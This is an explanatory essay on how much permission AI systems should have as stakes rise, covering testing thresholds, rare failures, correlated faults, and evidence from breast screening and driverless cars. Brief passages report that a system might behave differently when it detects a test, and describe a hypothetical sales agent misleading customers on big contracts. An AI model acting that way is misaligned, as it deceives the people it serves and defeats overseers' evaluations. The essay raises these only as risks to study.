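The cut-off depends on how good the system is. In general, testing is never worthwhile if d is at least (1 − p) × H / (p × B). If B and H are equal and the system is right 60% of the time, testing can be worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than two thirds of the benefit. If the system is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 5%. An approval step that made sense for last year's model can therefore do harm with a better model this year, even if the step is equally quick and accurate.

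All this applies to a system that the organisation would otherwise let act. If the system were only 40% likely to be right, the organisation would hold it back and gain nothing, so it would have less to lose by checking. Even if the delay destroyed half the benefit, a test would gain 0.4 × 0.5 × S, or 0.2S, less its cost. In an emergency, then, a check is more useful for a system that the organisation would otherwise hold back than for one it already trusts enough to use.

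Real checks are also imperfect. With no delay, a check that catches 90% of wrong actions but blocks 5% of right ones would gain 0.14S, compared with 0.2S for a perfect check. Human reviewers may be less accurate than that.

### When to stop testing

An organisation can also test the system itself before letting it act, but it has to decide how many cases to run. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this kind of problem during the Second World War. The tester looks at the evidence after each test and stops once it is strong enough for or against the system, so the number of tests isn't fixed in advance.

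Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong, and right 95% of the time, or weak, and right 80% of the time. A right answer is 0.95 / 0.80 times as likely from a strong system, so it multiplies the odds that the system is strong by about 1.19. A wrong answer is four times as likely from a weak system, so it divides those odds by four. Starting from even odds, 27 right answers in a row are enough to reach odds of 100 to 1, and each wrong answer cancels about eight right ones.

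The odds at which to stop testing depend on the stakes. Suppose each test case costs $10, and let L be the loss from either mistake, accepting a weak system or rejecting a strong one. Another test is worth running as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than $10. The best error rate is roughly proportional to the cost of a test divided by L, so if the loss is ten times as large, the error rate should be about a tenth as high. The figures below are approximate.

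| Loss from a wrong decision (L) | Best chance of accepting a weak system | Average tests for a strong system | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | 48 | $480 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 73 | $730 |
| $1 million | 0.01% | 97 | $970 |

The stakes rise a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of tests only about doubles. Each test multiplies the odds, so making the odds ten times as strong takes about 25 more tests, whatever the starting odds. The number of tests therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes.

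The intuition that we should be surer when more is at stake is therefore partly right. An organisation that can go on testing cheaply should be about 99% sure before it stops in the first row, and about 99.99% sure in the last. But if testing had to stop early, the organisation should still go with whichever answer looked more likely, because the two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold for acting is 50% in every row.

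The result also depends on the loss from each test being the same whatever the stakes. If each test instead uses up a share of the benefit, as every minute of scanning does for a stroke patient, that loss rises in proportion to the stakes, so the right amount of testing stays the same.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Waiting can be useful even without a test to run, if information will arrive by itself. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that could be developed. People can still build on it next year if they leave it wild now, but they can't get the wilderness back once they build. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, developing it now gives up the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option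 value*, and it exists even for people who don't dislike risk.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete an old archive, which would save $100,000 in storage costs. There is an 80% chance that nobody needs the files. If somebody does, deleting them will leave the company $100,000 worse off. Deleting now is therefore worth $60,000 on average. The company will learn from an audit next month whether anyone needs the archive, but waiting for it would reduce the savings by $5,000. The company would then delete the files only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $95,000, or $76,000, on average, which is $16,000 more than deleting now.

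If the company could restore the files for $10,000, deleting them now would be worth 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $10,000, or $78,000, so the company would have no reason to wait. It would also have no reason to wait if no audit were coming, because it would know no more in a month than it does today.

Missed benefits can be irreversible too. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an intruder is copying customer files from a server, and it can stop the theft by wiping the server. Stopping a real theft would save $100,000, and wiping the server over a false alarm would lose $100,000. An engineer could confirm the theft within an hour, but by then the intruder would have taken 40% of the files. Acting now is worth 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $100,000, or $60,000, on average, and waiting is worth 0.8 × $60,000, or $48,000. The company can't undo either the wipe or the theft, so a rule that made the agent wait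 for approval before any irreversible action would cost the company $12,000 on average.

A better choice would be to disconnect the server until the engineer arrives. If that costs $1,000 in lost business, it is worth about $79,000, because it stops a real theft and destroys nothing if the alarm is false. Courts do something similar when they grant a temporary injunction until trial. An action like this, which keeps both options open, is often the most valuable thing a developer can give an agent, and its value rises with the stakes.

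### Failures too rare to find

Wald's method needs so few tests partly because strong and weak systems give such different results. It needs far more tests to distinguish a system that fails once in 10,000 cases from one that fails once in 1,000, because both pass almost every test.

If a system fails at a rate r, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. With a thousand clean trials, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level, but can't distinguish a system that fails once in 2,000 cases from one that never fails.

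"95% confidence" means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how common safe systems are, as it did with Kaplow's drivers.

The highest failure rate at which acting is worthwhile is B / (B + H), or one minus the confidence threshold. The 3/n bound then gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show that a system fails no more often than that.

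| Harm divided by benefit (H / B) | Required reliability | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 300 | $3,000 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 3 million | $30 million |

Here the testing grows in proportion to H / B, not with its logarithm. If harm and benefit rise by the same factor, H / B stays the same and a few more tests are enough. But if harm rises a hundredfold while benefit stays the same, the tester needs a hundred times as many trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/r trials instead of 3/r to show the same failure rate, so 30,000 trials become roughly 47,000.

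Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, and nobody can run that many. Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by adding backups. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 uses, and the aeroplane is lost only if both fail, the combined rate is one in ten billion, and 300,000 trials of each part without a failure are enough to support it. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Two AI models trained on much the same data may well make the same mistake on the same case, and the second then adds little protection.

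The bound also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If a payments agent handles 30,000 ordinary invoices without a mistake, that is very little evidence of how it would handle an invoice that a fraudster designed to fool it.

A company that can't run enough trials can reduce H instead. Suppose an agent's typical action is worth $10, but it can access a $10 million account. The company would need about three million clean trials to show that the agent is reliable enough. If the company caps each payment at $10,000, and the agent can't get around the cap by splitting a payment, about 3,000 clean trials would be enough.

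## When does possible harm grow faster than possible benefit?

Capping the payments an agent can make limits the possible harm (H) without reducing the benefit (B) of its ordinary work. Most serious tasks have no such cap, and people often assume that H then grows faster than B as the stakes rise. If it does, the confidence threshold, H / (B + H), rises too. There are several good reasons to expect H to grow faster in particular tasks, but most of them can also make missed benefits grow faster.

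### Risk aversion and ruin

Losing half your savings usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, because the lost money would have bought things you need more than whatever you would buy with the extra money. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which measures how much good a given amount of wealth does its owner. A common choice is the logarithm, where each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

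Suppose an AI system can place an even-money bet, which either wins or loses a fraction f of its owner's wealth. If the owner starts with 1, a win leaves 1 + f and a loss leaves 1 − f. In utility, B is ln(1 + f) and H is −ln(1 − f), so

confidence threshold = −ln(1 − f) / [ln(1 + f) − ln(1 − f)]

| Share of wealth at stake (f) | Utility gained by winning (B) | Utility lost by losing (H) | Confidence threshold |
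|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.30 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.69 | 4.61 | 87% |

In every row, the possible gain equals the possible loss in dollars, but the loss matters more as it approaches the owner's entire wealth. At 100%, the loss in utility is infinite, so the owner should refuse the bet unless it is certain to win. The harm depends on the share of wealth at risk, not the number of dollars. A $20,000 mistake could close a small shop but would barely affect a large bank, so the bank has no reason to be more cautious about a $20,000 decision than a $20 one.

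Risk aversion can also lower the threshold. Suppose a security agent suspects that an intruder is about to wipe a company's records, which would destroy 90% of the company's value. Disconnecting the servers would prevent this but cost 10% of the company's value, whether or not the attack is real. In dollars, B is 80% of the company's value and H is 10%, so the threshold is about 11%. With logarithmic utility, it is only about 5%. The worst outcome here comes from holding the agent back, so a risk-averse owner should let it act on weaker evidence.

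In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used an economic model to estimate how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. In one version, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. If risk aversion is set to 2 (logarithmic utility corresponds to 1), utility has an upper limit, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9%. Even unlimited consumption would raise that figure only to 7.1%, because people who are already well off gain little from more money.

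If AI halves the death rate as well as raising growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Society would then need to be 71% sure of surviving, rather than 95%. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones describes these gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risk.

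Someone who makes many similar decisions has less reason to be risk-averse than someone who makes one. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma thinks a human coordinator making this choice once could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But a designer whose software will make the choice 100 times should choose the gamble. Gambling every time would save 150 people on average instead of 100, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%.

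Thoma's calculation assumes that the 100 rescues succeed or fail independently. If they all relied on the same faulty map, the software could choose the gamble 100 times and save nobody.

### One fault in many places

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems, and each system has a 0.1% chance of failing. The systems might fail independently, or they might all run one model with a 0.1% chance of a fault that disables every hospital at once.

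| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 10 failures | About 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Average failures in the worst 1% of outcomes | About 4 | 100 |

The bottom row uses expected shortfall, a measure that Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* to show how risk changes as an organisation adds agents. If faults are independent, adding agents brings the proportion that fail in the worst outcomes closer to the average, but if the agents have a fault in common, adding more doesn't reduce that proportion.

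A shared fault doesn't raise the confidence threshold by itself. If each failure costs $1 million regardless of how many others occur, the average loss is $1 million whether the faults are shared or independent. The threshold rises only if failures do more damage when they happen together. For example, patients can go to a neighbouring hospital if one fails, but not if they all do. If each failure costs $10 million when all 1,000 hospitals fail together, the total loss is $10 billion, and a 0.1% chance of that is an average loss of $10 million.

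*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a backup agent built on the same model as the original can fail on the same inputs. Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI trading agents that received misleading information. Their tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random noise, because the agents failed together. Using more providers did not address the main cause. Real markets have features that could strengthen or weaken this effect.

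Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the size of an outbreak depends on how many other agents each compromised agent infects on average. If the number is 0.9, an outbreak reaches about ten agents on average before it stops. If it is 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of all the agents, however many there are. In the second case, doubling the number of agents makes outbreaks about twice as frequent and twice as large, so expected harm quadruples while useful work only about doubles. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak to about 6% of the total, unless an attacker started one in several groups at once.

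Holding a system back can also be a shared mistake. If a regulator wrongly bans a good diagnostic system, all 1,000 hospitals lose its benefits, and none of them collects the evidence that would show the ban was wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) prove a related result about people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record. If they all see the same record, a few early failures can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Separate groups that keep their own records are less likely to all make that mistake.

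Hedden and Raghavan also defend the use of one algorithm by many organisations, mainly in hiring. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That defence doesn't work for diagnosis, because a shared fault could lead to a wrong diagnosis for every patient with a particular disease. They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove when all the decisions come from one algorithm. This point applies better to diagnosis, because a hospital group could correct a shared fault everywhere with one update, if it noticed the fault in time.

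### When the system is less reliable on serious tasks

A system may also make more mistakes on high-stakes tasks. This doesn't change the confidence threshold, but the system may no longer meet it. Suppose a shop's threshold is 95% for every refund, and its AI agent decides 99% of ordinary $40 refunds correctly but only 90% of unusual $4,000 ones. The agent should handle the small refunds alone but not the large ones.

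One reason is that serious cases may be rare, so the system has little data about them. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose planks sag most where the supports are far apart. If half the gaps between supports are 2 metres and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the longer gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Gans argues that, similarly, users run into a model's weak areas more often than a simple average suggests. Doubling the number of supports halves every gap, but people still spend 80% of the distance over the longer ones.

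This is a reason to restrict a system on unfamiliar tasks, which are not always the serious ones. Strokes are serious but common, so a medical system's training data may include thousands of cases. A user who can tell where the gaps are can rely on the system elsewhere, and Gans shows that this can make a system worth using even if it shouldn't be trusted blindly. People also have less experience with rare cases. A doctor may see a rare disease only once in a career, so handing the case to a person could make a mistake more likely.

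Another reason is that criminals prefer valuable targets. If a forged invoice costs a fraudster $500 to prepare and has a 10% chance of fooling a payments agent, forgery is profitable only for invoices above $5,000. An agent with an excellent record on small invoices may therefore do much worse on large ones. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers have more reason to target a model that many organisations share, because one weakness may let them into all of those organisations.

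Attackers can also exploit caution, for example by setting off false alarms and stealing files while a security agent waits for human approval.

Tests may miss these problems. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a system that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and then fail in real use. That is especially worrying if the system's aims differ from its users' aims.

### Systems with different aims

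Suppose a company trains a sales agent to close as many deals as possible. The agent may serve customers well on ordinary orders because satisfied customers buy more. But on a contract worth millions, misleading the customer may be the surest way to close the deal, in which case the same aim conflicts with the customer's interests.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that an AI system's aims must match a person's more closely for some decisions than for others before the person should delegate them.

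Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Even if the system and the person want the same things, the person must completely trust the system's judgement. For example, if the person learns that the system expects an investment to earn at least $100, they must expect the same. If their aims might differ, the requirement is stricter. The system must prefer whichever option the person would prefer after learning what the system believes and wants. These requirements are strict because "every possible decision" includes any choice on which they would still disagree, and the person would lose by delegating that choice.

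Delegating a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile with much weaker alignment. People hire financial advisers despite the fees, because a good adviser may still leave them better off. Herrmann and colleagues say whether to delegate depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how well its aims match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

They illustrate reach with two people, Alice and Bob, who may open boxes that contain gains or losses. Each amount listed for a box is equally likely.

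| Box | Possible contents | Average | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3 or 9 | 2 | Alice or Bob |
| 2 | −8, −4 or 12 | 0 | Alice or Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2 or 3 | −1.67 | Alice or Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, and both want to make as much money as possible for Alice. Each leaves box 3 closed because it loses money on average. If Alice is equally likely to face any of her three boxes, she makes 0.67 on average. If Bob is equally likely to face any of the five, he makes 1.90 for her on average. Alice should therefore delegate even though Bob is no better at judging boxes, and she would still make more by delegating if he charged a fee of 1.

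Now suppose somebody else pays Bob for every box he opens, so he opens all of them, including box 3. He still makes 1.57 on average for Alice, so delegating to him is still worthwhile. But if he could also open a sixth box that always loses 20, her average would fall to −2.03. A Bob who shared her aims would leave the sixth box closed and make 1.58. Bob's aims haven't changed, but they do Alice much more harm when he has a more dangerous option.

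Connecting an AI agent to more powerful tools may let it do valuable work that nobody else could do, but it may also give the agent new ways to do harm. A company can keep much of the benefit by giving the agent only the tools it needs for a particular task.

Herrmann and colleagues note that as the stakes rise, trial and error becomes less useful for learning whether delegating works. A shop can let an agent handle 1,000 small refunds and then check the results, but a company can't use this method to find out whether an agent would make a mistake that bankrupts it.

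### When some people gain and others are harmed

Expected value adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can justify harming some people to benefit others. If an AI system runs a chemical plant, the owners may make more money while the neighbours face a risk of leaks. The owners can pay to repair a neighbour's damaged roof, but they can't compensate a neighbour who has died. Compensation makes up for less of a harm the more serious it is, which is a reason to give more serious harms more weight.

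The neighbours may not have agreed to the risk either. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) argues that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system can be wronged if that person neglects their responsibilities. The argument also applies to withholding a system. If a hospital refuses one that would catch more cancers, its patients depend on that decision too, and the hospital probably hasn't asked them.

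Thoma discusses a rule that when we make a risky choice for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should choose as the most risk-averse reasonable person would. This rule would protect the plant's neighbours, who face all of the danger and get little of the profit. It gives less guidance about a stroke patient, because both treatment and delay could be disastrous.

People may also disagree because some consume more than others. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's model values a year of life at six times annual consumption for an average American, but at only 2.5 times for someone who consumes half as much. Suppose using an AI system for another year would raise each person's consumption by 10% but carry a 2% risk of extinction. The expected loss from that risk would equal 12% of a year's consumption for the average American, but only 5% for the poorer person. The first should reject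 the system and the second should accept it, but they can't choose separately because extinction would kill them both.

*Contractualism* is a moral theory that asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. Hedden and Raghavan discuss how the philosopher Kathleen Creel uses it to defend job applicants who are rejected everywhere because employers share an algorithm. Creel thinks these applicants could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Many contractualists also think that small benefits to many people can't justify a grave harm to one person. On that view, saving a million customers $1 each wouldn't justify seriously endangering someone who lives near the plant. But the same view can favour letting a system act. If a system could save one patient's life at a cost of $1 to each of a million people, the patient would have the strongest objection to holding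 it back.

Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. If an AI system gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient dies, the hospital has caused the death, but if the system stays off and the patient dies of a stroke, the hospital has only failed to prevent it. Suppose causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one. If one life is at stake either way, the confidence threshold rises from 50% to 75%. It is still 75% with 100 lives at stake, so the distinction makes the rule stricter but doesn't make it tighten as the stakes rise. The rule would tighten only if the distinction mattered more for serious harms, such as if it applied to deaths but not to lost money.

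A consequentialist, who judges choices by their results, would reply that the patient dies in both cases. The philosopher James Rachels made a similar point in 1975 with a story about two men who each want to kill a young cousin for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first. A defender of the distinction could answer that both men are so wicked that the difference between their actions is hard to notice.

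The distinction between causing and allowing harm seems weaker for a hospital than for a passer-by, because a hospital has a duty to treat its patients. If it adopts a rule that makes them wait, knowing that more of them will die as a result, it can't easily claim that it merely allowed those deaths. The distinction is stronger for the chemical plant, whose owners have no duty to make more chemicals but do have a duty not to poison their neighbours.

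### When the benefit grows faster

In an emergency, the possible benefit can rise while the possible harm falls. Suppose the right treatment always saves a patient and the wrong one always kills them. If the patient has a 10% chance of dying without treatment, the right treatment adds 10 percentage points to their chance of survival and the wrong one subtracts 90, so the confidence threshold is 90%. If the patient has a 90% chance of dying without treatment, the threshold is only 10%. A wrong treatment can do less harm to a sicker patient, which is also part of the case for approving drugs for terminal illnesses on weaker evidence.

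The benefit can also grow faster when something limits the harm. Suppose an AI system suggests a molecule that might become a drug, and testing it safely in a laboratory costs $50,000. If a successful drug would be worth $50 million, the test is worthwhile when the molecule has more than about a 0.1% chance of success. If the drug would be worth $500 million, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, because a failed test still costs $50,000.

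However, the limit must apply to everyone's losses. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets could gain $10 million from an action that might do $1 billion of harm to other people. Bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to $10 million, so its threshold is 50%. If it counted the harm to everyone else, its threshold would be about 99%. The prospect of ruin can therefore make a company careful with its own money but too careless with other people's safety. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to buy enough insurance to pay its victims.

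Higher stakes also strengthen the case for an AI system that is more accurate than the only available person, because its advantage over that person grows with B + H. The system must still meet the threshold for acting at all.

| Condition | What should happen to permission as stakes rise | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| B and H grow by the same factor, and nothing else changes | Stay the same | Any of the conditions below |
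| A wrong action could ruin the owner | Tighten | Holding the system back could also ruin the owner |
| Many sites share a fault, and failures do more damage together | Tighten | A shared ban could cause large losses everywhere |
| Serious cases are less familiar to the system | Tighten | People may have even less experience with them |
| Attackers choose more valuable targets | Tighten | Attackers may benefit from delay |
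| The system's aims differ from its users', and serious tasks give it more harmful options | Tighten | The company can remove the dangerous options |
| The harm falls on people who don't benefit or consent | Tighten as the harm becomes harder to compensate | Holding back could harm others just as badly |
| Causing harm is worse than allowing it by a fixed factor | Start stricter, but tighten no further | The factor could grow with the severity of the harm |
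| The outcome without action gets worse | Loosen | A wrong action could also do more damage |
| Something limits the harm from a wrong action | Loosen | The limit may not cover harm to other people |
| The alternative is less reliable than the AI system | Loosen | Doing nothing may be better than both |

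## Is a human decision-maker the safer choice when stakes are high?

Tightening an AI system's permission usually means that a person must make or approve the decision. Whether this makes the task safer depends on how well that person does. Many people assume a person is the safer choice for a serious decision, even when they know the system is more accurate.

### Choosing the weaker expert

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm despite knowing that it is more likely to succeed than a human. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this aversion depends on how serious the decision is. The researchers asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would carry out a service for customers. They told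 the students that the algorithm succeeds 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Each student earned €4 if the service succeeded, which the researchers determined by drawing a card from a pack with matching odds.

Each student considered only one of six services, and first rated its seriousness from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Students who chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
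| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

For the three most serious services, 49% of students chose the expert, compared with 29% for the other three. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people usually take more care over important decisions. Choosing the expert cost a student 40 cents on average, whichever service they considered.

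However, the services also differed in how established their automation was. Computers were already forecasting the weather in 2020, when the experiment took place, but few people had ever ridden in a driverless car. When the researchers grouped the services that way, they found a difference almost as large. With only six services, nobody can fully separate the two explanations.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, ran a follow-up study to address this criticism. All 150 students had the same task of basing a business decision on advice from either a management consultant who is right 60% of the time or a computer program that is right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company, and the other half read that a failure could threaten its existence. In the first group, 17% chose the consultant,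 compared with 31% in the second.

The result supports the original finding, but not very strongly. If seriousness made no difference, a gap like this would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The gap was much wider among the 99 business students, where the share choosing the consultant rose from 12% when little was at stake to 36% when the company's survival was. But subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 other students, among whom the share fell from 30% to 21%. That reversal may be chance in such a small group, but it makes the business students' result less convincing.

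Even someone desperate to avoid bankruptcy should have chosen the program over the consultant, because both options led to the same two outcomes, success or failure, and the program made success more likely. The students may have doubted the stated success rates, or wanted a person to hold responsible if things went wrong. They also earned the same €1 for a success in both versions, so the serious consequences were imaginary. People who write rules for AI could share the students' preference and assign serious tasks to people without checking whether people or AI do them better.

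### Breast cancer screening

Before a hospital or regulator can compare two success rates, someone has to measure them, and researchers have done this most thoroughly in breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system helped radiologists detect cancers and determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms the system scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10.

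The system was therefore allowed mostly to advise. It could remove the second radiologist's review, but it couldn't clear a woman or call her back for more tests without the first radiologist.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer, so AI support caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

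These figures can be put into the earlier rule for comparing two decision-makers, under which the AI arrangement is preferable when (q − p) × (B + H) < k. The value of p is 0.805, q is 0.738, and k is the cost of the extra reading. B + H is the difference between a right result and a wrong one, which in this case is what a woman with cancer gains if screening finds it. The comparison leaves out women without cancer because both arrangements cleared the same share of them.

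Suppose finding a cancer at screening is worth $100,000. The left side is then −0.067 × $100,000, or −$6,700 for each woman with cancer. At $1 million, it is −$67,000. The left side is always negative and the cost of the extra reading is always positive, so AI support is better at any stakes. Insisting on two radiologists does more harm as the value of finding a cancer rises.

The gap of 6.7 percentage points may exaggerate the benefit, though. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it (6.4 versus 5.0), but the number that appeared between screenings was only slightly lower (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000), which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening anyway, and a few might never have made anyone ill. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the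 lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was useful.

The trial compared people who had AI support with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how well the system would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested that on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. Google's system had no permission, because its answers didn't affect anyone's care. It found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures are lower than in Sweden, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted more cancers that weren't found at screening. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist.

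Per 1,000 women, the system would find about 1.8 more cancers than the radiologist but raise about nine more false alarms, or five for each additional cancer. If every alarm led to a recall, the system would be the better reader as long as finding a cancer is worth more than five unnecessary recalls. Most people would probably accept that trade. Under a harm-only rule that counted unnecessary recalls but not missed cancers, the radiologist would be the better choice.

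Sometimes a human decision-maker is little or no safer than an AI system. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that an AI system set to clear the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist found 68.3% of cancers, while the radiologist found 68.6%. If that gap is real and seven women in every 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist would have to read nearly 50,000 mammograms to find one more cancer than the system, so the cost of the radiologist's time matters a great deal.

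These accuracy figures soon go out of date. In the Norwegian comparison of software versions, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Accuracy can also change when a system moves to new sites. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, the new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold for raising an alarm had to be reset.

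### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have much more freedom than the screening software. Under certain conditions, they do all the driving without human supervision. Without these taxis, most passengers would still make the trip, but with a human driver.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The difference varied by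 city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo reports that over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The independent study found a similar pattern, with 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. The cars' advantage over people is therefore larger for more serious crashes, whereas a rule that reserves serious matters for people would be based on the opposite assumption.

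Both comparisons have limits. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would handle a country lane in snow. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep. A sober, experienced taxi driver would be a tougher comparison and, for some passengers, a more realistic one.

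A system can also perform well on average but do one task badly. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026, after Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The company said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Even so, nearly every human driver knows to stop for a school bus, so people may well be safer than the cars in this situation.

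Putting human drivers back in all the cars would solve the school bus problem, but it would probably also bring back many of the crashes that the cars now avoid. Waymo could instead keep its cars off certain streets when children are travelling to and from school, until someone shows that the fix works.

Having a human supervise an AI could be less safe than leaving either one fully in control. Many ordinary cars now steer and brake for themselves but require the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that drivers' attention fades because this supervision is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. The driver is still legally in charge but may be looking at their phone when the car makes a mistake.

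### How review fails

Reviewers of AI agents have much the same problem as drivers of partly automated cars. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight depends on. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research rather than a new experiment.

One cause is the number of approvals. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a single task, and users who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop reading. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs four minutes to check an action properly, which allows for 120 checks. If the company sends them 600 actions, each gets 48 seconds, including the few that could do serious damage. Requiring approval for more actions can therefore make review of the most important ones worse.

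People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Suppose a loan officer working alone would spot 60% of the bad loans that a system recommends approving. If the officer sees the recommendation first and accepts it without thinking nine times out of ten, they will spot only 6%. The q in the inequality must therefore be the person's accuracy when tired and looking at the system's answer, not when rested and working alone.

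Reviewers also lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Sorting tasks by stakes can make this worse. If an AI system handles all the routine cases, people see only the rare and serious ones and lose the daily work that used to prepare them. A company that measured its staff's accuracy before introducing the system may be relying on an outdated figure.

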